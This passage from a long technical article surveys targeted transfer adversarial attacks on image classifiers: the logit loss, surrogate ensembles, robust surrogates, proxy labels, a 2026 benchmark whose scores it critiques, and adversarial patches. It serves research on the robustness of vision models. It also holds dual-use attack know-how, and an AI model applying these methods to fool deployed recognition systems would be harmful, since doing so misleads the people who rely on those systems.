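| ResNet-50 | 3% | 46% | 86% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% | 51% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 32% |

The pictures computed on four surrogates had changes of about 30 rather than 23. The larger changes can't explain the improvement, because pictures computed on a single surrogate did no better with changes of 31. The attack did have an advantage against each of the three ResNets, since the other two were always among the surrogates. The results for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet are therefore a better guide to how the attack performs on an unfamiliar architecture.

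The last column shows that the target label often reached the top five even when it didn't come first. On GoogLeNet, it came first for 11% of the pictures and second to fifth for another 21%. Random labelling would put it in the top five only 0.5% of the time. Liu and colleagues didn't report label probabilities, so we can't calculate how much the target label's probability rose on the victim model.

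Even the four surrogates returned the target label only 63% to 99% of the time, because the loss can be low when the average probability is high, even if one network still gives the target a low probability. If the target has a probability of 0.0001% on all four, the loss is 13.8. Raising it to 100% on three of them and leaving the fourth near zero gives an average of 75% and a loss of 0.29, so raising the fourth can lower the loss by at most another 0.29.

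### A commercial service with its own labels

Liu and colleagues also submitted their pictures to Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition. They knew nothing about its networks or training pictures. Its labels differed from ImageNet's, so an exact match with the target label was often impossible, and they judged for themselves whether the returned labels were close to the target in meaning.

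Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the original for 57% of the pictures computed on VGG-16, and labels close to the target for 2%. For the pictures computed on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. When a picture of a viaduct was altered to target "window screen", Clarifai's labels included "window" and "wall". For a picture of rosehips with the target "stupa", a Buddhist monument, they included "Buddha" and "temple".

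Liu and colleagues call this measure subjective, and a lenient judge could find a match fairly easily among several labels per picture. But only 2% of the first set passed, and both sets used the same 100 photographs and target labels, so leniency alone is unlikely to explain the 18%. The second set also had larger changes, however.

### Why cross-entropy stops too early

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, suspected that targeted transfer had failed partly because of the loss. Most attackers used cross-entropy, which in terms of the logits is

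$$L = -\ln p_t = -z_t + \ln\big(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}\big)$$

To see how strongly it pushes the target's logit, we differentiate with respect to z_t:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = -1 + \frac{e^{z_t}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}} = p_t - 1$$

The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit is p_t − 1, where p_t is the target's probability. It is −0.999 when p_t is 0.1%, so a small increase in the logit lowers the loss by almost the same amount. It is −0.5 at 50% and −0.0001 at 99.99%. The derivatives for the other labels' logits equal their probabilities, which add up to 1 − p_t, so they also approach zero as p_t approaches 1. One of Carlini and Wagner's loss functions failed on the flat start of the S-curve, where p_t is near zero. Cross-entropy has a large gradient there, but its gradient nearly vanishes at the flat end, where p_t is near 1.

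Zhao and colleagues' alternative is to drop softmax and use the target's logit directly:

$$L = -z_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = -1$$

The derivative is now the same at every probability, so the calculation can keep raising the logit long after the surrogate first assigns the target label to the image.

The shrinking gradient can't be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues used gradient-sign steps, which stay the same size however small the gradient is, unless it rounds to zero. The gradients of the two losses also point in different directions. Cross-entropy raises the target's logit relative to those of its strongest rivals on the surrogate, so part of the change to the image goes into lowering those rivals, which may not be the strongest ones on the victim. The plain logit loss depends only on the target's logit. It also clearly outperformed the Carlini–Wagner loss, which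 uses logits but also pushes down the strongest rival. Zhao and colleagues suggest that lowering the rival interferes with raising the target's logit.

### Three hundred steps instead of twenty

Earlier experiments on targeted transfer had typically stopped after 20 steps or fewer. Zhao and colleagues ran 300 steps on each of 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs from a 2017 competition, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They combined three known methods for improving transfer: carrying over part of the previous gradients, smoothing the gradient across neighbouring pixels, and randomly resizing and padding the picture at each step. Only the random resizing made much difference when used alone. They suggest that it keeps the perturbation from depending too closely on the surrogate.

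The next table gives targeted success rates for some of the tested pairs. DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network whose layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly.

| Zhao and colleagues: surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | Cross-entropy, 300 steps | Logit loss, 20 steps | Logit loss, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 42.6% | 29.3% | 72.5% |
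| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1% | 19.4% | 17.2% | 43.7% |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 11.2% |
| Inception v3 → ResNet-50 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 2.9% |

In the first row, the two losses perform almost equally after 20 steps but are 30 points apart after 300. More steps would probably not have made the single-surrogate images of 2016 work on an unseen model, because Liu and colleagues had already run 100 steps, using cross-entropy and no random resizing.

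The choice of surrogate matters as much as the loss, and transfer can work much better in one direction than the other. Images computed on ResNet-50 reached the target on VGG-16 62.7% of the time, but images computed on VGG-16 reached it on ResNet-50 only 11.2% of the time. Zhao and colleagues point to the shortcuts between layers in ResNet and DenseNet as a possible explanation, since earlier work had linked them to better transfer. They had no firm explanation for the low rates on Inception v3.

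With several surrogates, the logit loss did much better than cross-entropy when no surrogate shared the victim's architecture. When the surrogates included close relatives of the victim, the two were nearly equal, with cross-entropy averaging 87.7% after 100 steps and the logit loss 88.1%. Tests on related networks can therefore hide a large difference between methods.

Easy target labels can mislead in the same way. Zhao and colleagues ranked the labels by their scores on the unaltered picture and aimed at different places in the ranking:

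| Rank of the target label before the change | 2nd | 10th | 200th | 500th | 800th | 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.9% | 76.7% | 49.7% | 43.1% | 37.0% | 25.1% |
| Logit loss | 83.8% | 81.3% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 65.1% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy does better when the target starts as the runner-up, but its success rate is less than half as high when the target starts in last place. Within a single image, a lower-ranked label has a lower baseline probability, so this also compares targets by baseline probability. Anyone who tested only runner-up labels would choose the wrong loss for an arbitrary target.

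### What a probability near 100% hides

The surrogate's probability can't show which of these pictures will transfer. If the target has only one serious rival, its probability depends on the gap m between their logits:

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

A gap of 6 gives a probability of 99.75%, and a gap of 20 gives 99.9999998%. The gap has more than tripled, but an attacker watching the probability would see almost no progress.

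Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, tracked this gap for 50 pictures computed on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the gap grew quickly in the first few steps and then levelled off, as further steps lowered the logits of the target and its rivals together. With the logit loss, both the target's logit and the gap kept growing, and VGG-16 classified far more pictures as the target label. Weng and colleagues got a similar effect from cross-entropy by dividing the logits by 5 or 20 before softmax. This temperature scaling delays the flat end of the S-curve.

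A large gap on the surrogate doesn't guarantee success either, because the victim may respond to different features of the picture. In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, every picture received the target label on the surrogate, but almost none received it on the other models. Measuring the target's probability on a victim requires running the picture on that victim.

### Google Cloud Vision

Zhao and colleagues also tested their pictures on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial recognition service, without using its output to improve them. They computed the pictures on all four architectures for 300 steps and submitted 100 whose originals the service had recognised correctly. The service returned the target label for 18% of the pictures made with the logit loss and 7% of those made with cross-entropy. The original label disappeared in 51% of cases for each loss.

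Here too, the service's labels didn't match ImageNet's exactly, so Zhao and colleagues accepted labels with a similar meaning. Google returned up to ten labels with scores of at least 50%, and the researchers counted a picture as a success if the target was anywhere among them, even if the original label was still there. This 18% is therefore easier to reach than a top-label rate on ImageNet, and it matches the Clarifai result only by coincidence.

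We can't calculate a gain in label probability from these answers. The scores don't sum to 1, so they aren't softmax probabilities, and the service hides every label below 50%. A target that appears at 55% might have started at 49% or close to zero. The sample was also small, so with 18 successes in 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 27%.

### Slightly robust surrogates

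So far, all the surrogates had ordinary training. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) kept the logit loss, the 300 steps and the 16/255 budget but used adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. The weakest of the three levels below is ordinary training. The next guards only against changes with a Euclidean distance of up to 0.1, a tenth of the distance for turning one black greyscale pixel white.

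| Springer and colleagues: victim model | Ordinary surrogate | Robust to 0.1 | Robust to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The improvement is largest on the two transformers, ViT and CLIP, which images made with the ordinary ResNet-50 hardly ever fooled. Springer and colleagues gave each of 1,000 photographs a different random target label and plotted how often the models already assigned that label to the unaltered photograph. This baseline is normally close to zero for random targets, so existing errors can't explain the improvement on the transformers.

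They attribute the improvement to shared features, the visual patterns that different networks respond to. An ordinary network relies partly on fragile patterns that tiny changes can create or erase, and many of these matter little to other networks. Light adversarial training makes fragile patterns less useful, so the surrogate depends more on patterns that other networks also use. Too much adversarial training makes the surrogate ignore some fragile patterns that the victim still uses, so a picture computed on the surrogate leaves those patterns unchanged.

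To test this, Springer and colleagues used another picture as the target instead of a label. They altered a photograph until the surrogate's second-to-last layer responded similarly to it and the target, then measured the cosine similarity between the victim's responses to the two. Over 9,900 pairs, the mean similarity on VGG-16 was 0.333 with the ordinary surrogate, 0.528 with the one robust to 0.1, and 0.333 with one robust to 5. On ViT, it rose from 0.066 to 0.206, then fell to 0.086.

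This rise and fall fits the explanation, but the similarities don't predict how success differs between victim models. CLIP had a similarity of 0.529 with the ordinary surrogate, higher than VGG-16's, yet only 0.4% of the targeted pictures worked on it. Every surrogate was a ResNet-50, so the best level of robustness may differ for other architectures.

The logit loss has less of an advantage over cross-entropy when the surrogate is robust. With a surrogate robust to 1, cross-entropy did better on seven of the eight convolutional victims, including VGG-16 (69.3% against 62.4%), while the logit loss still did better on ViT and CLIP.

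Comparisons between papers are less reliable than comparisons within one. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the logit loss and 300 steps, Springer and colleagues reached 43.6% on Inception v3, where Zhao and colleagues had reached 9.4%. On VGG-16, Zhao and colleagues did better, with 62.7% against 40.0%. The two groups used different photographs and software, and networks with the same name can have different parameters.

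### When the two models share no labels

The attackers on Clarifai and Google had to hope that the service's labels included something similar to their target. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have …*, studied this situation under controlled conditions. They grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broad labels, such as "snake" and "large vehicle", and divided the labels into two sets of 15. They trained surrogate models on one set and victim models on the other.

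If the target is "snake" and the surrogate has no such label, the attacker needs to use one of the surrogate's other labels as a stand-in, which Inkawhich and colleagues call a proxy. To find one, they ran ordinary pictures from each of the surrogate's labels through the victim and counted how often it returned each of its own labels, recording the results in a table called a correspondence matrix. The victim often labelled lizards as snakes, so "lizard" could serve as the proxy for "snake".

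They then moved pictures towards the proxy in two ways. The output method took ten steps using cross-entropy on the surrogates' final output. The inner-layer method trained small classifiers to detect the proxy from the surrogates' internal activations, then changed the picture until those classifiers detected the proxy in it. The success rates below are averages over six victims. All the starting pictures had their correct labels, so the baseline success rate was zero.

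| Inkawhich and colleagues: target label | Proxy label | Output method | Inner-layer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| Snake | Lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Beetle | Insect | 8.1% | 32.0% |
| Beetle | Spider | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% |

An attacker can therefore make a victim assign a chosen label even if the surrogate lacks that label. But a strong link in the correspondence matrix isn't enough, since all five pairs had one. With "boat" as the proxy, the inner-layer method made the victims mislabel 59.9% of the pictures. If those errors had been spread evenly over the 14 wrong labels, about 4.3% of the pictures would have been labeled as large vehicles, twice the actual rate.

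The original label also matters. With "lizard" as the proxy, 84% of monkey pictures were classified as snakes, but only 32% of clothing pictures were. The comparison between the two methods probably understates how well the output method can work, because it used ten steps with cross-entropy, and Zhao and colleagues found that targeted transfer is weak under those conditions.

The inner-layer method also worked on larger label sets. Inkawhich and colleagues computed pictures on ImageNet networks and tested them on networks trained on Places365, which has 365 scene labels. The success rate averaged 44% for eight targets with a matching ImageNet label and 26% for twelve without one. Using "mountain tent" as a proxy for "campsite" succeeded 59.5% of the time, but using "geyser" for "hot spring" succeeded only 6.6% of the time.

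An attacker who can also query the victim model succeeds much more often. For one pair on the broad labels, with "monkey" as the proxy for weasels and their relatives, the inner-layer method alone succeeded 24% of the time. Adding 1,000 queries raised this to 81%, while 1,000 queries starting from the unaltered picture succeeded only 30% of the time.

Models that answer in free text, such as PaliGemma 2, have no fixed list of labels to match. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that altered pictures could also mislead commercial image-text models. In two of the settings they tested, success rates across six models ranged from 22% to 100%.

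## One surrogate model tested against twelve others in 2026

The same attack can have very different success rates in different papers, as the logit loss did on Inception v3, so attacks are hard to rank across papers. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published a benchmark that tests many attacks under the same rules. For 25 of the attacks, it reports how often each model returned a label chosen in advance.

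Most of the altered pictures come from a single surrogate, an ordinary ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues scored them on thirteen models, including ResNet-50 itself, so only twelve of the scores test transfer. The attacks used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and their supplied target labels. Each colour value could change by up to 16/255 in total and 1.6/255 per step. Untargeted attacks ran for ten steps, just enough to reach the limit, and targeted attacks ran for 300.

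Eight of the models had ordinary training. Four are convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-16, Inception v3 and MobileNet-v2, a small network designed for phones), and four are transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The other five are defences:

- AT is an adversarially trained network.
- HGD passes the picture through a denoising network before classifying it.
- RS, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the picture and returns the most common label.
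- NRP uses a network trained to remove deliberate changes.
- DiffPure adds noise to the picture and then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove it.

### How the leading attacks work

In *Everywhere Attack*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues attribute many failed transfers to a mismatch between the image regions an attack focuses on and those that matter most to the other network. They used VGG-16 to alter a photograph so that it would be labelled "marmoset", then mapped which regions most affected each network's score for that label. The lower part of a flower crown mattered most on VGG-16, while on ResNet-50 it was the lower right of the picture, where the attack had done little, and the attack failed.

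Their remedy is to build evidence for the target label all over the picture. At each step, the computer divides the picture into a 4-by-4 grid and picks nine of the sixteen blocks at random. For each one, it makes a copy of the picture with everything outside that block replaced by a uniform average colour. It then runs these nine copies and the whole picture through the surrogate and calculates one gradient that moves all ten towards the target label. Over 200 steps, the computer picks each block about 112 times, so every part of the picture has to provide evidence for "marmoset" by itself.

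To check the explanation, Zeng and colleagues measured how much of the victim's important region the surrogate's region covered:

$$C = \frac{|A_{\text{victim}} \cap A_{\text{surrogate}}|}{|A_{\text{victim}}|}$$

Here A is the set of pixels that matter most for the target label. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, average coverage over 200 pictures rose from 0.378 to 0.645 on ResNet-50 and from 0.251 to 0.504 on Inception v3. Some of this rise comes from how coverage is defined, because if the surrogate's region grew to fill the whole picture, coverage would equal 1 for every victim, wherever the victim's region was. The success rates are better evidence that the method helps.

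Clean feature mixup (CFM) mixes the surrogate's internal activations for the altered picture, at several layers, with activations from other, unaltered photographs chosen at random. The alteration then has to produce the target label despite traces of, say, a bus or a beach. A change that depends on one delicate pattern in the surrogate is unlikely to manage this, so the calculation favours changes that work under many conditions.

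L2T, short for "learn to transform", varies the picture instead of the activations. Many attacks apply a fixed kind of transformation at every step, such as resizing or shifting, while L2T learns which combination to use as the attack proceeds. Its inventors designed it for untargeted attacks, but Wang and colleagues gave it a target label to see how it would compare.

TTP and M3D train a generator, a network that takes a photograph and produces the altered version in one pass. Most of the computation happens during training, so altering another photograph afterwards is quick. TTP trains its generator until the surrogate's outputs for altered photographs are similar to its outputs for real pictures of the target. It compares the label probabilities for the two sets, and also how the pictures within each set resemble one another. M3D trains its generator against two classifiers at once and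 penalises differences between their outputs, on the theory that a change that affects different classifiers in the same way is more likely to work on another.

TTP needs a separate generator for every pair of surrogate and target label. Zeng and colleagues calculated that testing it with four surrogates and all 1,000 ImageNet labels would take 4,000 generators, so they used ten that TTP's inventors had released. Wang and colleagues do not state how many target labels their TTP and M3D scores cover. Since some labels are much easier to reach than others, a score based on a few labels may not be comparable to one based on hundreds.

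### Scores on the ordinary models

The table gives targeted success rates in percent, with the plain logit loss for comparison. The last row is calculated from the seven rows above it and leaves out ResNet-50.

| Wang and colleagues: victim model | Logit loss | CFM | Everywhere | L2T | TTP | M3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 57.2 | 99.1 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 71.1 | 88.5 |
| VGG-16 | 22.8 | 54.2 | 64.2 | 80.5 | 71.8 | 89.2 |
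| MobileNet-v2 | 16.7 | 62.9 | 72.7 | 88.6 | 52.4 | 79.8 |
| Inception v3 | 19.4 | 46.9 | 44.5 | 79.4 | 32.8 | 59.0 |
| ViT | 2.4 | 21.6 | 23.0 | 41.5 | 8.0 | 32.5 |
| PiT | 5.5 | 38.1 | 46.0 | 75.3 | 12.6 | 35.8 |
| Visformer | 24.7 | 63.7 | 72.6 | 93.6 | 47.8 | 76.4 |
| Swin | 10.5 | 46.0 | 54.7 | 84.3 | 30.5 | 60.5 |
| Mean without ResNet-50 | 14.6 | 47.6 | 54.0 | 77.6 | 36.6 | 61.9 |

L2T did best on every unseen model except VGG-16, where M3D was ahead. An attacker with one ordinary ResNet-50 could expect to get a chosen label on most of these models about four times out of five. In 2016, single-surrogate success rates averaged below 2%. With 1,000 pictures, the margin of error for a success rate near 50% is about 3 percentage points, so small differences, such as the one between CFM and Everywhere on Inception v3, may be due to chance.

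ViT was the hardest ordinary model to fool for all six attacks, but this resistance didn't extend to transformers in general. Visformer, which combines attention with convolutional layers, was easier to fool than Inception v3 for every attack. L2T's success rate averaged 73.7% on the four transformers and 82.8% on the three unseen convolutional networks. ViT accounts for the whole gap, since the other three transformers averaged 84.4%.

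The scores do not support two of the benchmark's conclusions. Wang and colleagues state that transformation-based attacks designed for a chosen label generally outperform untargeted ones, but the four designed for a chosen label averaged 20.7%, compared with 31.9% for the five untargeted ones. They also state that Everywhere is the best transformation-based attack on nearly all models and defences, but L2T, from the same group, beat it on eleven of the thirteen models and tied on the other two.

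An attack's success at producing any wrong label also doesn't predict its success at producing a chosen one. OPS, which calculates gradients through randomly transformed and slightly perturbed versions of the surrogate, was the best untargeted attack in the benchmark. On the seven unseen ordinary models, it produced a wrong label 96.5% of the time on average, but the chosen label only 23.7% of the time, even though targeted attacks had thirty times as many steps. For L2T, the averages were 85.5% and 77.6%.

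Everywhere's score also depends on what it is combined with, because it is an addition to other attacks. Zeng and colleagues tested it with several of them, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the same budget:

| Victim model | Logit loss alone | Logit loss with Everywhere | CFM alone | CFM with Everywhere | Everywhere in the 2026 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 9.1% | 22.3% | 41.4% | 55.3% | 44.5% |
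| VGG-16 | 61.9% | 69.3% | 77.2% | 81.9% | 64.2% |
| Swin | 13.4% | 28.8% | 41.5% | 54.2% | 54.7% |

Everywhere improved both CFM and the logit loss on all three victims, but CFM without it still beat the logit loss with it every time. The benchmark's ranking of Everywhere above CFM could therefore reverse if someone combined Everywhere with a weaker attack. The improvement was smaller in absolute terms for the hardest targets. When the target was always the least likely label, adding Everywhere raised the logit loss's average over four victims from 25.8% to 36.1%, compared with 38.6% to 49.7% for random targets.

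### How many hits chance would give

The same attacks perform very differently against the defences. The next table compares the plain repeated-step method, which transfers poorly, with L2T and OPS. The first three columns count any wrong label, and the last two count only the label the attacker chose.

| Wang and colleagues: defence | Repeated steps, any wrong label | L2T, any wrong label | OPS, any wrong label | L2T, chosen label | OPS, chosen label |
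|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 39.7% | 48.6% | 60.9% | 0.2% | 45.2% |
| HGD | 5.9% | 85.5% | 98.1% | 86.8% | 70.0% |
| RS | 26.2% | 39.6% | 69.4% | 0.0% | 36.3% |
| NRP | 42.3% | 80.2% | 92.5% | 2.7% | 48.8% |
| DiffPure | 8.7% | 42.1% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 39.1% |

L2T's 0.2% success rate on the adversarially trained model is two pictures out of 1,000. A classifier that picked labels at random would choose the target label for one picture on average, and for two or more about 26% of the time, so this score alone is no evidence that the attack had any effect. The 2.9% on DiffPure is also low, but it is 29 pictures, far too many to be chance.

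Together, the 24 targeted attacks other than OPS, whose scores on the defences are strange, produced 24,000 altered pictures. The adversarially trained model gave 23 of them (0.096%) their target label, almost exactly the chance rate of 0.1%.

These hits aren't spread evenly across the attacks, though. The seven attacks with the highest averages across all thirteen models each hit the target on two or three pictures, and the other 17 each hit it on one or none. The hit rate is 0.21% for the strong attacks and 0.05% for the weak ones, so the strong attacks may have a very small real effect. But all the attacks used the same photographs, and one or two unusually easy pictures could account for most of the hits.

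Random guessing is also a slightly high baseline, because a classifier that gets most pictures right is less likely to return an unrelated label by accident. If it were wrong on 38% of the pictures and its errors fell evenly on the other 999 labels, it would return a randomly chosen target label 0.04% of the time, which is close to the rate for the 17 weak attacks. Running the unaltered photographs through each defence and counting how many already get their target label would measure the baseline directly.

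HGD offered hardly any protection when L2T aimed for a chosen label. L2T succeeded 86.8% of the time, more often than on Inception v3, which has no added defence. The repeated-step method succeeded on HGD only 5.9% of the time, compared with 39.7% on AT, so anyone who judged the two defences by that attack alone would pick HGD, even though it fails against L2T.

### Errors that were there before the attack

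The attack hardly transfers to any other model, yet the most resistant model, which was adversarially trained, gives a wrong label on 39.7% of pictures. This is probably because it mislabels many photographs before anyone alters them. Wang and colleagues count every wrong label as a success, whether or not the attack caused it.

The choice of attack mattered much less on the adversarially trained model than on Swin. On Swin, the repeated-step method produced a wrong label for 15.7% of pictures, while MEF, the strongest gradient-based attack tested, did so for 88.3%. On the adversarially trained model, the rates were 39.7% and 47.6%, and no attack scored below 38.4%.

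The benchmark doesn't give this model's clean error, the share of unaltered pictures it gets wrong, so we can't calculate how much of the 40% the error explains. We can calculate what different values would imply. Let e be the clean error and r the reported rate. If the attack never turns a wrong label into a right one, the share of initially correct pictures that it spoils is

$$\frac{r - e}{1 - e}$$

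| Attack on the AT model | Reported rate | Share spoiled if clean error is 38% | Share spoiled if clean error is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated steps | 39.7% | 2.7% | 13.9% |
| L2T | 48.6% | 17.1% | 26.6% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 36.9% | 44.1% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 52.9% | 58.3% |

If the clean error were 38%, nearly all of the repeated-step method's score would come from images that were already misclassified before the attack, and at 30%, about three-quarters of it would. The scores in the column are similar across attacks, which suggests a clean error near the upper end of this range. However, some photographs may be so close to a change of label that almost any disturbance of this size changes it, which would also give weak and strong attacks similar scores. Scoring the unaltered pictures, and copies with random noise, would separate these explanations.

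*ViT-EnsembleAttack* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with the benchmark, avoids the problem. It starts with 1,000 photographs that all of its surrogate and victim models, including adversarially trained ones, labelled with almost 100% accuracy, so an attack that did nothing would score close to zero. However, photographs that every model gets right are probably easier than average to classify, so the success rates may be too low for ordinary photographs.

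The adversarially trained model is still vulnerable to DRA, the attack in the last row of the table. DRA first retrains the surrogate so that its gradients better match the way real pictures vary, then uses it to compute the changes. The adversarially trained model already mislabels 38% of unaltered pictures, and DRA spoiled more than half of the labels it got right.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found a similar weakness using 2,000 ImageNet photographs and pictures altered on different kinds of surrogate. Adversarially trained models resisted changes computed on ordinary networks but were surprisingly vulnerable to changes computed on other adversarially trained models. These attacks were untargeted, so they don't show that a chosen label would transfer as easily. But the benchmark's near-zero targeted success rates are for an attacker using an ordinary ResNet-50, and one with a better-matched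 surrogate might succeed more often.

Zeng and colleagues also found that a surrogate with very light adversarial training worked better against Swin, a victim without defences. The logit loss with Everywhere reached the target 41.6% of the time using a ResNet-50 trained this way, compared with 28.8% using an ordinary ResNet-50.

### The printed formula and the OPS row

The benchmark's formula for the success rate is

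$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(f(x_i') \neq y_i\big)$$

where N is the number of altered pictures, and the term in the sum is 1 if the classifier f gives picture i any label other than the correct one, and 0 otherwise. This is the untargeted success rate. For targeted attacks, the condition should be that f returns the target label, but the paper prints no second formula.

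The scores show that Wang and colleagues must have used a targeted formula for most of the targeted results. On the adversarially trained model, every untargeted attack scored at least 38.4% by the printed formula. If they had also used that formula for the targeted pictures, rates between 0.0% and 0.3% would be almost impossible, because the attacks would have had to correct nearly all of the model's mistakes.

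OPS is the exception, with targeted success rates of 36.3% to 48.8% on AT, RS, NRP and DiffPure, compared with 0.0% to 2.9% for L2T. OPS's rates on these four are also higher than its rates on ordinary models, apart from the surrogate. It supposedly reached the chosen label on 45.2% of pictures on the adversarially trained model but only 19.7% on VGG-16, which has no defence. Its rate on HGD was 70.0%, or 2.6 times its rate on Inception v3. For the six attacks in the first table, that ratio was between 1.1 and 1.8.

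These five scores may count any wrong label as a success, which would make them quite ordinary for an untargeted attack. The 45.2% on the adversarially trained model is a little above the 40% that weak untargeted attacks reach on it, and the other four scores lie between the untargeted scores of the repeated-step method and those of OPS.

It is also possible that OPS does reach chosen labels on defended models. It was unusually good at producing wrong labels on them (88.9% on DiffPure, compared with 42.1% for L2T), so its changes seem to survive cleaning and noise better than those of other attacks. This would not explain why VGG-16 was so much harder. The cause is unknown, and until someone repeats the test, these five scores are poor evidence that any attack can force a chosen label past these defences.

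The oddity also affects the ranking. OPS and CFM have the same printed average of 37.7% over the thirteen models, although CFM reached the target twice as often on the seven unseen ordinary models. SVRE, an attack that uses several surrogates, also has a strangely high score of 18.1% on NRP. It reached the target on only 9.2% of pictures on ResNet-50, and no other targeted attack except OPS scored above 3.5% on NRP.

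### New weights, saved files and computing time

The widely used software library torchvision includes newer ResNet weights, trained with more varied alterations of the training pictures. Wang and colleagues recommend these weights because they make the networks more robust. Using them is sensible for new tests but makes comparisons with older papers harder.

Success rates for the logit loss can differ widely between studies. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Zeng and colleagues reported 61.9% on VGG-16 and 9.1% on Inception v3, almost the same as Zhao and colleagues had. In the 2026 benchmark, the rates were 22.8% on VGG-16, nearly two-thirds lower, and 19.4% on Inception v3, about twice as high. Differences in the model weights or in how each group implemented the attack could explain these changes.

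In the benchmark, the logit loss failed on 42.8% of pictures on ResNet-50 itself, even with full access to the network and 300 steps. Some attacks that use cross-entropy, such as SU, succeeded on 100% of pictures there. The logit loss does not penalize high scores for other labels, so a competing label's score may have risen along with the target's.

A similar discrepancy appears for untargeted attacks in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which used software from the same research group. It reports that P2FA, an attack on a network's internal features, made a ViT mislabel 16.2% of pictures and a Swin 33.4%, while Wang and colleagues report 43.7% and 83.2%. Both tests used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, but they may have used different versions of the two transformers.

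*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* leaves the surrogate out of its averages, which matters most when attacks transfer poorly. SU averages 10.8% in the 2026 benchmark, but 7.7 points of that come from its perfect score on the surrogate, ResNet-50. Its average on the other twelve models is 3.4%.

Wang and colleagues advise saving altered pictures as image files before scoring them, and name PNG and JPG as suitable formats. PNG stores the rounded colour values exactly, but JPG compression changes them and can remove the fine patterns an attack depends on, as it did with most of Gupta and colleagues' dotted pictures. A paper that follows the advice should therefore give the format and, for JPG, the quality setting.

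They also recommend reporting how much computing an attack needs. Everywhere runs ten pictures through the surrogate at every step, so 200 steps take about as much computing as 2,000 steps of a simple attack. A fair comparison would give the simple attack the same computing time, or at least show that extra steps no longer help it. The generators do most of their computing before the first picture is altered, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how many pictures the attacker wants to alter towards the same label.

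### The probabilities behind a success rate

A success rate measures only how often the target label came first. Everywhere moved 23.0% of pictures to the target on ViT, but the target's probability on those pictures might have been 99% or 30%. On the other 77%, the target might have come a close second, or its probability might have barely changed from the baseline.

Suppose two attacks each succeed on 230 of 1,000 pictures. The first gives the target label a probability of 99% on its successes and 0.0001% on its failures, for a mean of 22.8%. The second gives it 35% on its successes and 30% on its failures, for a mean of 31.2%. A slightly larger perturbation budget might turn many of the second attack's failures into successes but would probably do little for the first.

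The near-zero scores on the defences are even harder to interpret. L2T made the target the top label for only two pictures on the adversarially trained model. For all the others, it might have raised the target's probability a thousandfold, from 0.0001% to 0.1%, left it unchanged, or lowered it, and the published success rate would be the same. Wang and colleagues' software is public, so anyone who reruns the attacks can save the target label's probability for each picture before and after the change, and its margin over the strongest rival label.

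## Visible additions: a printed patch, a pasted object and a handwritten word

The attacks in the 2026 benchmark spread a faint change over the whole picture. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can instead completely replace just one part. Such a patch has a practical advantage because anyone can print it and put it in front of a camera.

### A patch for "toaster" in any scene

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, set out to make a patch that produces the target label "toaster" whatever else the picture shows. They computed a single patch p for all pictures by maximising

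$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\big[\ln \Pr(\text{toaster} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

Here x is a photograph, l a location in it, and t a size and rotation. A(p, x, l, t) is the photograph with the patch p pasted in at that location, size and rotation, and 𝔼 is the average over random choices of x, l and t. The computer randomly picks a photograph, location, size and rotation, and pastes the patch in. It then takes one gradient step to raise the probability of "toaster", changing only the patch, and repeats the process with new random choices.

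A patch trained on one photograph could exploit whatever lies beside it. When the surroundings keep changing, adjustments that help in only some scenes tend to cancel out, and the patch accumulates those that help almost everywhere. Maximising the mean logarithm of the probability also favours patches that work everywhere. Suppose one patch gives "toaster" a probability of 99% in nine scenes out of ten and 0.0001% in the tenth, while another gives it 50% in all ten. The first has the higher mean probability (89% against 50%), but the second scores better in training because its mean logarithm is higher (−0.69 against −1.39).

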